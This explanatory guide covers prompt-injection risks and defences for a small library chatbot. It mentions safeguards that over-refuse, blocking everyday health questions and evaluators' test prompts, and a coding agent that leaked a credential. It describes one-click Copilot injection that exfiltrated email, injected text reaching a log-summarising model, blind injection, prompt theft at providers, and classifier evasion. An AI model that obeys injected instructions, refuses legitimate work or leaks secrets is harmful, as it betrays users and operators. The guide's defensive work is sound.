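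One of Copilot's safeguards distinguishes the user's instructions from outside content. Pre-filled links are hard for it to handle because the attacker's words arrive as a user message, with access to whatever the user has connected.

The danger is greater if the link also submits the question. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a flaw in Copilot Personal, the consumer version. An ordinary link only filled in the question box, so the user still had to press Enter. An undocumented addition to the link's address made Copilot run the question as soon as the page opened. In tests, Varonis used this to extract information from a connected email account and send it to an outside server. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches on August 18, 2026. Varonis found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

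Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes another one-click flaw in Copilot Personal that Microsoft has patched. Some of Copilot's protections covered only the start of the exchange. Varonis advises vendors to treat pre-filled questions as untrusted throughout the process, including any follow-up requests.

At a minimum, the user should have to press a button to send a pre-filled question. The button helps only if the user reads the question first, and someone who has just clicked "Summarize with AI" has little reason to. The assistant could also show that the text came from a link, and ask for confirmation before it follows the question's instructions to change its memory or open a connected account.

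Millbrook's chatbot has no memory and no access to borrowers' accounts, so a pre-filled question could do little more than produce a misleading answer on the library's real website. If the library later let logged-in borrowers ask about their loans, a link on the town's Facebook page could make the chatbot look up the loans of anyone who clicked. The list of loans would appear only on that borrower's screen, unless the chatbot or the page could send it somewhere else.

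## What changes when questions and answers are logged?

A copy of a visitor's conversation may remain after they close Millbrook's help page, even if they never shared it. Services keep logs to bill customers, trace faults and investigate complaints. A minimal log entry contains the question and the answer, while a full entry contains the whole request, including the system prompt, retrieved passages, earlier turns and tool descriptions, as well as the answer and any tool calls.

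The application resends earlier turns with each new question, so a log of full requests repeats them too. In a five-turn conversation, the first question appears in five entries. If the visitor asks the library to delete that question and a librarian removes only one entry, four copies remain.

Several companies may keep such records:

| Who handles the request | What they can record |
|---|---|
| The library | The question and answer, plus the assembled prompt if its own software builds it |
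| A plugin company | Everything it puts in the prompt, and the answer |
| A router or reseller | The complete request and response |
| The company running the model | The complete request and response, and the tokens the model received |
| A monitoring company | Whatever any of the others sends it |

A router, also called an aggregator, takes requests through one connection and forwards them to many companies that run models. A request may pass through several routers, and each has access to the whole prompt and response, as McDaniel (2026) explains in *Dragos Canary Study*, a post for GitGuardian, which sells tools for keeping secrets out of prompts. Some businesses run a similar program themselves, called a gateway, between their applications and their model providers. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack on one such gateway, LiteLLM.

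### One password, thousands of copies

Suppose Millbrook uses Prompt B, which contains the password for the room-booking system. A visitor who wants the password has to get it out of the model, which may refuse, but someone who gets into a log of full requests can read it there.

If the chatbot answers 200 questions a day and the library keeps full requests for 90 days, its log contains 18,000 copies of the password. Every other company that keeps full requests for 90 days has another 18,000. Changing the password makes all these copies useless, but the discount rule in each logged request would still be readable and correct.

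The library could log a version number instead of the system prompt and keep the text of each version in one protected file. This would remove the copies from the library's own log, but not from logs kept by others.

In November 2026 an intruder broke into servers at NEAR AI, which runs models for other businesses. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) reports that logs exposed two customers' API keys, the codes their software uses to sign in. The intruder also took chat history, settings and logs belonging to 18 AI agents, and on November 8 could have watched requests as the server processed them. Keeping logs for less time might have reduced the exposure of keys and the theft of agent data, but it would not have protected requests during processing.

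### When another model reads the log

Suppose the head librarian has a model summarise the week's questions every Friday. A visitor's message from Tuesday then reaches a second model as part of the text to be summarised. If the message contains an instruction and the summariser follows it, a direct injection has become an indirect one. This can happen even if Millbrook's chatbot ignored the instruction on Tuesday, because the log still contains the question.

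The summariser may also be a better target than the chatbot. During a chat, the chatbot's context window contains the visitor's own conversation and the library's hidden context. On Friday, the summariser's context window contains everyone's questions, so one visitor's text could distort how the summary describes the other questions or cause it to repeat some of them. The summariser may also have tools that the chatbot lacks, such as one for emailing staff.

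Other uses of the log carry different risks. Hostile text might lead a model that grades answers to give a bad one full marks, and the library might then keep the wrong version of its prompt. A model that searches old conversations would read the hostile text only when someone's search retrieved it, perhaps months later.

There is little public evidence of attacks through logs, and concern about them rests mostly on related attacks. David C gives the example of a CV with hidden text telling a recruiter's model to approve the applicant. A stored question could carry instructions to a model in much the same way. Cross's article on GPT-6 Sol reports a lower score for the model against indirect injection (97.13%) than against direct injection. The tests probably differ too much for an exact comparison, but an instruction that fails against a chatbot may meet a weaker defence when another model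 reads it in the logs.

The attacker's main difficulty is that they can't see the summary, or even know that one exists, but this doesn't rule the attack out. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes "blind" prompt injection, in which attackers tried to make agents run system commands without seeing the output directly, and used a separate channel to learn whether the attempt had worked. Those attacks did not go through logs.

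David C passes on a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing a party's text should have only that party's privileges. An anonymous visitor can't email the staff or read other people's questions, so the rule, applied strictly, would forbid Millbrook's Friday summary. The library could instead have a model assign each conversation separately to one of ten fixed topics, and have an ordinary program count the results. A hostile question could then do little harm beyond putting its own conversation under the wrong topic.

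### Two million planted secrets

The best evidence on who reads prompts after a customer sends them comes from Dragos, a company that secures industrial systems. Its researchers planted traceable secrets in prompts, as Moore (2026) describes in *Three breaches, endless leaks*. They measured the exposure of prompts and did not test whether a model follows instructions that a visitor injects.

Between July and November 2026, Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained its own web links and credentials, known as canaries. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains that the credentials included real keys to empty Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts that recorded every use. Because each secret appeared in only one prompt, Dragos could trace any use of it to that prompt and to the model, router and privacy setting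 involved.

Dragos found signs of attackers inside three companies that host models, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) dates the earliest break-in to mid-July. In the largest break-in, the attacker took every request Dragos sent to one company during a few short periods in late October. Those requests included a couple of hundred AWS keys. The attacker tested some keys within hours, then looked for more credentials and tried to add new users, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*.

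Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the company had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying traffic as it arrived, though KBY Technologies points out that this has not been confirmed. If Dragos is right, no retention setting could have protected those requests.

At the other two companies, the attackers stole some requests that Dragos had marked for zero data retention. Under this setting, a company does not routinely store prompts and responses after processing them. Moore said the setting doesn't help when the attacker is already inside. An intruder can copy a prompt while the server is handling it, so these thefts don't show that the companies failed to follow the setting.

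Resellers could collect prompts without breaking into any system. On one marketplace, which sends each request to the cheapest seller, sellers turned on logging and kept the requests they received. One person on a home connection in France took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in by hand. The same person also tested an AWS key that had been sent to a router, which was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The router's operator says the forwarding has stopped.

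Dragos also traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred unidentified systems along them. One seller was adding about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. A chatbot like Millbrook's, which has three sentences of instructions, could therefore also be receiving a page or more of text written by a stranger.

An earlier study, reported in VPNCentral's *AI router flaws let attackers inject malicious code and steal sensitive data*, also planted AWS credentials and found that 17 free routers accessed them. Nine routers inserted malicious code into the tool calls they returned, so a router can alter an answer as well as read it.

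### What a used secret proves

Nobody could guess an AWS key, so when somebody uses one, it must have leaked from the prompt that contained it. The use alone doesn't show which company on the route leaked it, or whether the thief also took the rest of the prompt. Dragos could narrow this down by comparing routes. For example, the same program opened the links sent to one Chinese lab's models even when US companies were hosting those models, which points to the lab rather than a particular router.

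An opened link is weaker evidence of theft than a used key, because security software often opens links to check where they lead. There is no reason for such software to sign in to a stranger's cloud account and add users.

This matters for the dispute over the Chinese lab, whose systems fetched links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and from about two-thirds of the requests marked for no data collection or zero retention. Dragos's study did not name the lab, but The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Dragos has identified it as MiniMax.

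MiniMax replied on November 24 that its security monitoring had extracted and stored links from some requests and automatically opened some of those links. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) summarises the notice, in which MiniMax says it has deleted the stored links and disabled the system on the routes it has confirmed. Apart from the links it opened, the company found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or responses had reached outsiders.

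The fetched links show that something recorded part of a request that the customer had asked nobody to keep, but they don't prove theft if that account is true. According to McDaniel, scrapers came back for links two or three days after a request, so the links must have been stored for at least that long.

Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, somebody posted the prompt's secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the link's first eight characters, so it concluded that the person was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. But a stored copy of the link alone would have been enough, and MiniMax admits to having kept links. If the provider was MiniMax, an employee investigating Dragos's report might have searched for those eight characters and pasted the result.

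MiniMax's explanation accounts less well for another observation. A program on a different cloud service tried to copy private code repositories mentioned in the prompts, but only for MiniMax's models.

An unused canary is only weak evidence that nobody read the prompt, because a thief may read it and ignore the bait. Dragos also chose which services and routes to test, so its results can't show how likely somebody is to steal an ordinary library question.

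### How other companies replied

OpenRouter, a large router that can carry many of these requests, removed three providers and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, the entry points for particular models. According to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), some of the withdrawals were precautionary, and the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. The company notified customers who might be affected and is adapting Dragos's method for regular testing. Neither company has named its three providers, so they may not be the same three.

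Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax models, was more cautious than MiniMax. It told customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of those models as exposed.

Together AI, another company that runs models, disclosed a leak of stored prompts. Its *Security event* covers prompts from June and July 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that the company had kept samples for testing in a private repository. An AI coding agent published a credential that opened the repository, and an outsider downloaded the samples, which included five decoy credentials planted by security researchers. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* reports that the outsider then tested secrets found in the prompts.

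This leak came from a copy that Together AI had made for a different purpose, not from the ordinary logs whose retention period customers might have asked about.

### What an operator loses without records

Storing nothing would prevent leaks from the library's own log, but it would also leave the library with no way to investigate an attack. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output and its tool calls. Attackers usually have to refine an attack over several attempts, so repeated failed tool calls may give an early warning.

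Some probing is visible only when messages are counted. Security Boulevard's *Attackers Probing Popular LLMs Looking for Access to APIs* (2026) describes a campaign detected by the security company GreyNoise, in which attackers sent the message "hi" 32,716 times and also asked how many states there are in the United States. They probably wanted to find out which model would respond without setting off an alarm. Nothing in a single "hi" would justify blocking it with a filter that examines one message at a time, but a simple count would show that something was wrong.

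A service can count repeated questions without keeping their text. A program can use a secret key to turn each question into a code, so that identical questions produce identical codes, and store only the codes. This would catch 32,716 copies of "hi", but not somebody who reworded a hostile request each time. A person or program has to read the questions to find that pattern.

### A retention choice for Millbrook

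Millbrook's chatbot can't see loans or take payments, so the library has little need for long records. Its visitors may still type private things, such as a question about books on divorce. Suppose staff review conversations once a week and most complaints arrive within a month. The library might then choose these periods:

| Record | Keep for |
|---|---|
| Question and answer | 30 days |
| Conversation connected with a complaint or suspected attack | Until staff close the case |
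| Date, model, hosting company, prompt version, retrieved pages and tool errors | 12 months |
| Full assembled prompt | Not kept |

If the library receives 200 questions a day, an intruder would find about 6,000 questions in a 30-day log and 73,000 in a one-year log. But with a 30-day log, the library can't investigate an incident it hears about more than 30 days later. Together AI announced its leak on November 21, 150 days after June 24, the earliest of the main dates involved.

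The 12-month record is meant for late announcements like that one. By then the library would have deleted the questions, but it could check whether it had sent anything to that company on the affected dates and whether the prompt it was using then contained a password. It would need to keep old versions of its prompt and web pages to reconstruct what the model had received. Even those would not show what a plugin company or reseller had added, or whether a forged role marker had arrived as a reserved token.

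The library could give two named staff members access to the text and record who opens it. If the plugin company keeps its own copy, the library should ask it to apply the same 30-day limit, because deleting the library's log does not delete the company's copy.

The provider's settings need a separate decision. A customer of OpenRouter can restrict requests to zero-retention endpoints and exclude companies that may store data. Opting out of training alone still lets requests go to companies that keep prompts for other reasons. According to Dragos, sending requests straight to the company that provides the model gives the least exposure available. With zero retention, the library can't count on the provider's records after an incident, so its own 30-day log matters more.

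Millbrook could also plant its own canary, such as a false booking password in the system prompt. If somebody tried to use the password, the library would know that the prompt had leaked, but not whether the person had taken it from a log or got the chatbot to reveal it.

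## Which defences reduce the risk, and by how much?

Logs help Millbrook investigate an attack afterwards. To stop an attack or limit the damage, the library can add checks when a question arrives, when the software builds the prompt, when the answer comes back and when the model calls a tool. Some checks have almost no drawbacks, but others block harmless visitors.

### Limits on length and rate

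A length limit needs the least computation of any check because it runs before any model does. The question about Saturday has 35 characters, so the library could reject anything over 300 without affecting many visitors. That would block long jailbreak templates and the 400-character message that Cybernews used against Lenovo's chatbot. A short instruction to abandon the task, like Goodside's in 2022, would still fit within the limit. The parent who writes a long complaint would have to shorten it.

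A rate limit restricts how often one visitor can try. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP recommends rate limits to prevent excessive use, which can run up an operator's bill. They also slow down an attacker who learns from each refusal. At the 0.05% failure rate that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol, a thousand independent attempts give a 39% chance of at least one success. With a limit of 20 questions a day, those attempts would take 50 days, with about a 1% chance of success each day.

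A quota protects a weak model much less. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) measured how often Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small open-weight model, obeyed a hostile instruction inside a text it was summarising. The most effective kind of attack worked about half the time. At that rate, two independent attempts have about a 75% chance of at least one success, so no usable quota would be low enough to prevent attacks.

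The library also has to decide what counts as one visitor. Everybody using the library's computers may share one internet address, so a quota per address could lock out a class of pupils. An attacker with many addresses could get around the quota.

Anthropic tries to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards by charging for certain requests that its classifiers block before the model responds. The charge applies only to the categories with the fewest false alarms, such as biology. If a provider did this for a library's public help page, the library would pay, not the attacker.

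### Delimiters around the visitor's text

When the software builds the prompt, it can put delimiters around the question to show where the visitor's text begins and ends:

```
The visitor's question is between the tags.
Answer it only if it is about the library.
<question>What time do you close on Saturday?</question>
```

Wrapping the visitor's question in tags adds a few tokens per question and gives Millbrook's single-string design a clearer boundary than the phrase "The visitor asks:". The gain is probably smaller in the separate-message design, where role markers already surround the question. The program should also encode any angle brackets that the visitor types, so that the question can't contain its own tags.

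David C cites Microsoft research in which marking data made injection harder, and adds that even simple tags can help. That advice is mainly about documents and emails, whose instructions a model should never follow. But the library wants the model to follow some of the requests in a visitor's question, and marking the question doesn't show which ones.

Delimiters also depend on the model following the instruction that explains them. In the Qwen test, a protective instruction in the prompt made no detectable difference to how often attacks succeeded, with 20 successes in 144 attempts without it and 18 in 144 with it. The samples were too small to rule out a modest effect, and a firmer system message did help the stronger models resist attacks in McCauley and colleagues' tests.

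### Input classifiers

An input classifier, often a small language model, scores each question before the chatbot receives it. The service blocks any question that scores above a threshold. With a lower threshold, the classifier flags a larger share of attacks (the detection rate) but also a larger share of harmless questions (the false-positive rate).

The crudest detectors look for suspicious phrases. David C warns against this approach because an attacker can reword a message in endless ways. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) compared a keyword filter of this kind with other detectors. The filter caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the main test, though it raised no false alarms there.

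Shire and Kim then tried 1,472 harmless prompts on topics such as computer security and system prompts. They took 872 from public collections and wrote the other 600 to resemble attacks. The table shows the results for the keyword filter and for four existing classifiers at their default settings.

| Detector | Attacks caught in the main test | Harmless security-related prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
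| Keyword filter | 3.5% | 22.9% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 36.9% | 15.2% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 42.0% | 18.0% |
| ProtectAI | 85.8% | 21.6% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 94.4% | 80.4% |

The researchers also trained three detectors. In the main test, the best one caught nearly all the attacks and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless prompts, but it flagged 31% of the security-related prompts from public collections.

Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem, because many of the false alarms had high scores. In one training run, the detector gave 32% of the harmless security-related prompts a score of at least 0.9 out of 1. Shire and Kim tried every threshold and found none that kept overall performance high while flagging fewer than 10% of the prompts from public collections. Training on extra harmless examples nearly eliminated false alarms on the prompts they had written themselves, but left many on the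 public ones.

Few people ask a library about prompt injection, so Millbrook's false-positive rate would be much lower than these. But the errors would affect particular visitors, such as a student looking for books on computer security or the parent who quotes the line her son typed.

The detection rate also depends on which attacks a study includes. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) found that PromptGuard 2 caught every attempt to extract hidden information but only 48.5% of jailbreaks, with false alarms on 0.4% of harmless prompts. Llama Guard caught 97.4% of plainly harmful requests but only 15.2% of extraction attempts. A library that wants to protect its prompt and one that worries about harmful requests would therefore choose different products.

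Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity, also showed that a test can overstate how well a classifier works. He trained classifiers on the activations of several models, using examples from 18 datasets. When the test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, the classifier for Llama 3.1 8B scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt 99.6% of the time. When he left a whole dataset out of training and tested on that, the figure fell to 91.2%. The classifiers had partly learned to recognise the datasets, many of which contained only attacks or only harmless text.

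*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested two production detectors and found that the attacks they confidently passed worked about as often as those they caught. This matters because a classifier that misses half of all attacks could still be valuable if the ones it missed didn't work. Against two small models, the passed attacks succeeded 39% to 44% of the time, and the caught ones would have succeeded 37% to 46% of the time. The detectors let through 53% to 68% of all the attacks that worked.

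### Why most alarms can be false

Even a detector with much better figures can produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose that 0.1% of one million questions are attacks, and that a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

attacks flagged: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950

harmless questions flagged: 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990

share of alarms that are right: 950 ÷ (950 + 9,990) ≈ 9%

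At 200 questions a day, Millbrook would receive about 73 attacks a year. The detector would catch 69 of them and flag about 729 harmless questions. If the library blocked everything flagged, it would reject about two harmless questions a day to stop one attack every five days. Blocking is not worthwhile if the worst likely result of an attack is a football report.

For half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Some products come close on ordinary text. On its harmless test set, *GuardrailAgent* (2026), which proposes a multi-stage defence, measured false-positive rates of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for PromptGuard and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service. But a detector that flags very little can also have a low false-positive rate, so an operator needs the detection rate from the same test.

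The proportion of alarms that are correct depends as much on how common attacks are as on the detector. If a new jailbreak template spread and attacks rose to 1% of questions, about 49% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A library could reasonably block flagged questions during such a period and only record them the rest of the year.

A second detector could also check the flagged questions. If it had the same rates and made independent mistakes, it would flag about 903 of the 950 attacks and 100 of the 9,990 harmless questions, so 90% of the questions flagged twice would be attacks. In practice, the same security-related words can mislead both detectors, so their mistakes overlap and the improvement would be smaller.

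### Attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that defences which had done well on fixed tests mostly failed against attackers who adapted to them. A detection rate from a fixed test therefore mainly measures protection against people who paste in known attacks. Many visitors to a public website do this, so the rate is still useful, but it is a poor estimate of how well the defence would work against somebody who reads each refusal and tries again.

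Before relying on a test result, an operator should check whether the testers knew how the defence worked, whether they could see its responses, and how many attempts they had. Shire and Kim's simulated attacker gets no feedback. Fomin warns that a classifier can do well on unfamiliar datasets and still fail against an attack written to evade it.

### Output classifiers

An output classifier checks the answer instead of the question, so it can catch attacks that looked harmless and need not react to attacks that didn't affect the answer. The service has to hold the answer back until the check is complete or risk cutting it off partway through a sentence.

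Anthropic has published the most detailed measurements of such a system at a major laboratory, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The system combines one classifier for the user's input with another for the model's output. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and used language models to generate training examples from it. The output classifier updates its score with every token, so the service can cut off an answer as soon as the score gets too high.

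In automated tests with jailbreaks about chemical weapons, the model refused more than 95% of the attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

People also attacked an earlier prototype for more than 3,000 hours, with rewards of up to $15,000, and none found a jailbreak that worked across all the forbidden questions. One reported jailbreak seemed to succeed because a programming error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

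An answer can look harmless to anyone who hasn't read the question, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, used an "exchange classifier" that evaluates the two together. It needed more compute than checking answers alone, so they added a lighter first stage that checks every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe on the model's activations, which sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

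The table compares four versions. A serious failure is an attack that got answers to more than five forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| Version | Compute cost (first version = 100) | Serious failures found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
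| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

These results are more informative than a fixed test because the human attackers could change their approach and were paid if they succeeded. The fall in cost is large and clear, but the gain in security from the first version to the last is less certain because failures were so rare. At the first version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 failures on average, with roughly a 12% chance of one or none. Experts outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without a probe, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

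The 0.05% in the last row is the share of all queries that the system flagged during a month-long trial on real traffic from December 2025. That share includes any real attacks, so the false-positive rate can't have been much above 0.05%. In the example with a million questions, that would mean at most about 500 false alarms instead of 9,990. The number of attacks the system missed that month is unknown.

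All these figures concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a narrow subject that interests few ordinary users. Safeguards that cover more subjects interrupt more people. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced the 85% cut in biology blocks after users had been blocked when asking everyday health questions, such as how to read a lab result. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to a weaker model.

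A provider's weapons classifier would let an insulting limerick through, so Millbrook could use a small second model to check whether each answer is polite and about the library. This would catch some off-topic answers that the chatbot's own instructions failed to prevent, but it would add a delay and a charge to every question. The checker would also make mistakes, and hostile text quoted in an answer might influence it.

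The library should test such a check on attacks that get past all the other defences, to find out what it adds. *GuardrailAgent* does this by measuring its output stage only on jailbreaks that passed the input stage and worked. Otherwise the output stage's measured benefit might include stopping attacks that would never have reached it.

### Matching answers against the system prompt

A simpler output check looks for pieces of the system prompt in the answer. OWASP recommends string-checking for forbidden content in general but gives no figures for how well this works. Millbrook's program could block any answer that repeats, say, five consecutive words of the system prompt. This check needs no second model and takes almost no time.

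However, this rule could block the correct answer to the visitor's first question if it were applied to Millbrook's full prompt, because the prompt contains the line "Saturday hours: 10:00 to 16:00", which the chatbot is supposed to repeat. The library would have to mark which lines are public and compare answers only with the rest.

Even then, the check catches copies but misses paraphrases and short fragments. It works best for a fixed string such as the booking password, which should never appear in an answer, but it could miss the password if the model wrote it in a slightly different form.

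### Permission checks outside the model

The checks so far try to stop attackers from fooling the model, or to catch its answer when they succeed. The NCSC post and OWASP's lists put more weight on limiting what an attacker gains. David C advises designers to rely on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that applies the same rule whatever the model writes. He suggests assuming that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. If the operator can't accept the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice. David C also tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

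OWASP takes the same position in its 2026 list. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the list recommends building the surrounding system on the assumption that somebody will eventually get past the model's instructions. In OWASP's announcement, the list's founder, Steve Wilson, calls this "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled". The 2025 edition advises giving the application as few privileges as possible, handling its functions in code, and requiring a person's approval for high-risk actions.

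Millbrook's chatbot currently has no access to borrowers' records, so the worst case is unpleasant text and a large bill. The library needs only to keep passwords and staff documents out of the hidden context, encode the output before displaying it, and set a spending limit.

Now suppose the library lets borrowers log in and ask the chatbot about their loans. A programmer could give the model either of these functions:

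```
get_loans(card_number)
get_loans()
```

If the model supplies the card number when looking up loans, a visitor could use an injection to make it supply a neighbour's number, and a system prompt that forbids this would be the neighbour's only protection. The model cannot change the borrower's identity if the library's server takes it from the login, so even an injection that worked every time would show visitors only their own loans.

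The second function is as dependable as a parameterised query because its protection also doesn't depend on how the model interprets a sentence. The code must still be correct, so OWASP recommends testing access controls as if the model were an untrusted user. The main drawbacks are programming time and some lost flexibility. For example, a parent couldn't see a child's loans until the library wrote a rule allowing it.

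This check doesn't stop attacks on borrowers through their own accounts. If the chatbot could cancel reservations, a link with a pre-filled question might cancel the reservations of anyone who clicked it and sent the question. The library could require borrowers to confirm each cancellation by pressing a button on its own page, outside the chat, that names the book. People stop reading such messages if they see too many, so the library should ask for confirmation before a cancellation but not before showing a list of loans.

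*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* proposes similar layers of approval and policy checks but does not test them with a real model. The lack of testing matters little for a function like `get_loans()`, since the server would apply the same rule to any model's request. The confirmation button's protection depends on whether borrowers read it, so the library would need to test it with them.

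### When the answer is the harm

Permission checks do little for a service that only produces text, because the answer itself may be harmful. A hateful reply, instructions for a crime or a wrong deadline for appealing against a fine can hurt someone without any tool call for the server to refuse. Limiting the model's actions therefore helps a chatbot with access to accounts more than it helps Millbrook's present help page. That page has to rely mostly on the model's training and on classifiers, both of which sometimes fail.

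The library could extend deterministic control to the chatbot's text by no longer letting the model write its own answers. Staff might write 40 approved answers and have the model choose one by number. The server would reject any output other than a number from 1 to 40, which follows OWASP's advice to define an output format and check it in code. An attacker who controlled the model's output could then get only the wrong approved answer. But the chatbot could no longer answer in Spanish unless staff had written a Spanish version, and it couldn't answer unusual questions that the approved answers didn't cover.

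Millbrook could use fixed answers for opening hours, fines and appeals, where a mistake could cost a borrower money or send them on a wasted trip, and let the model write book recommendations freely. The library would then accept that a determined visitor might occasionally make the model write a rude one.
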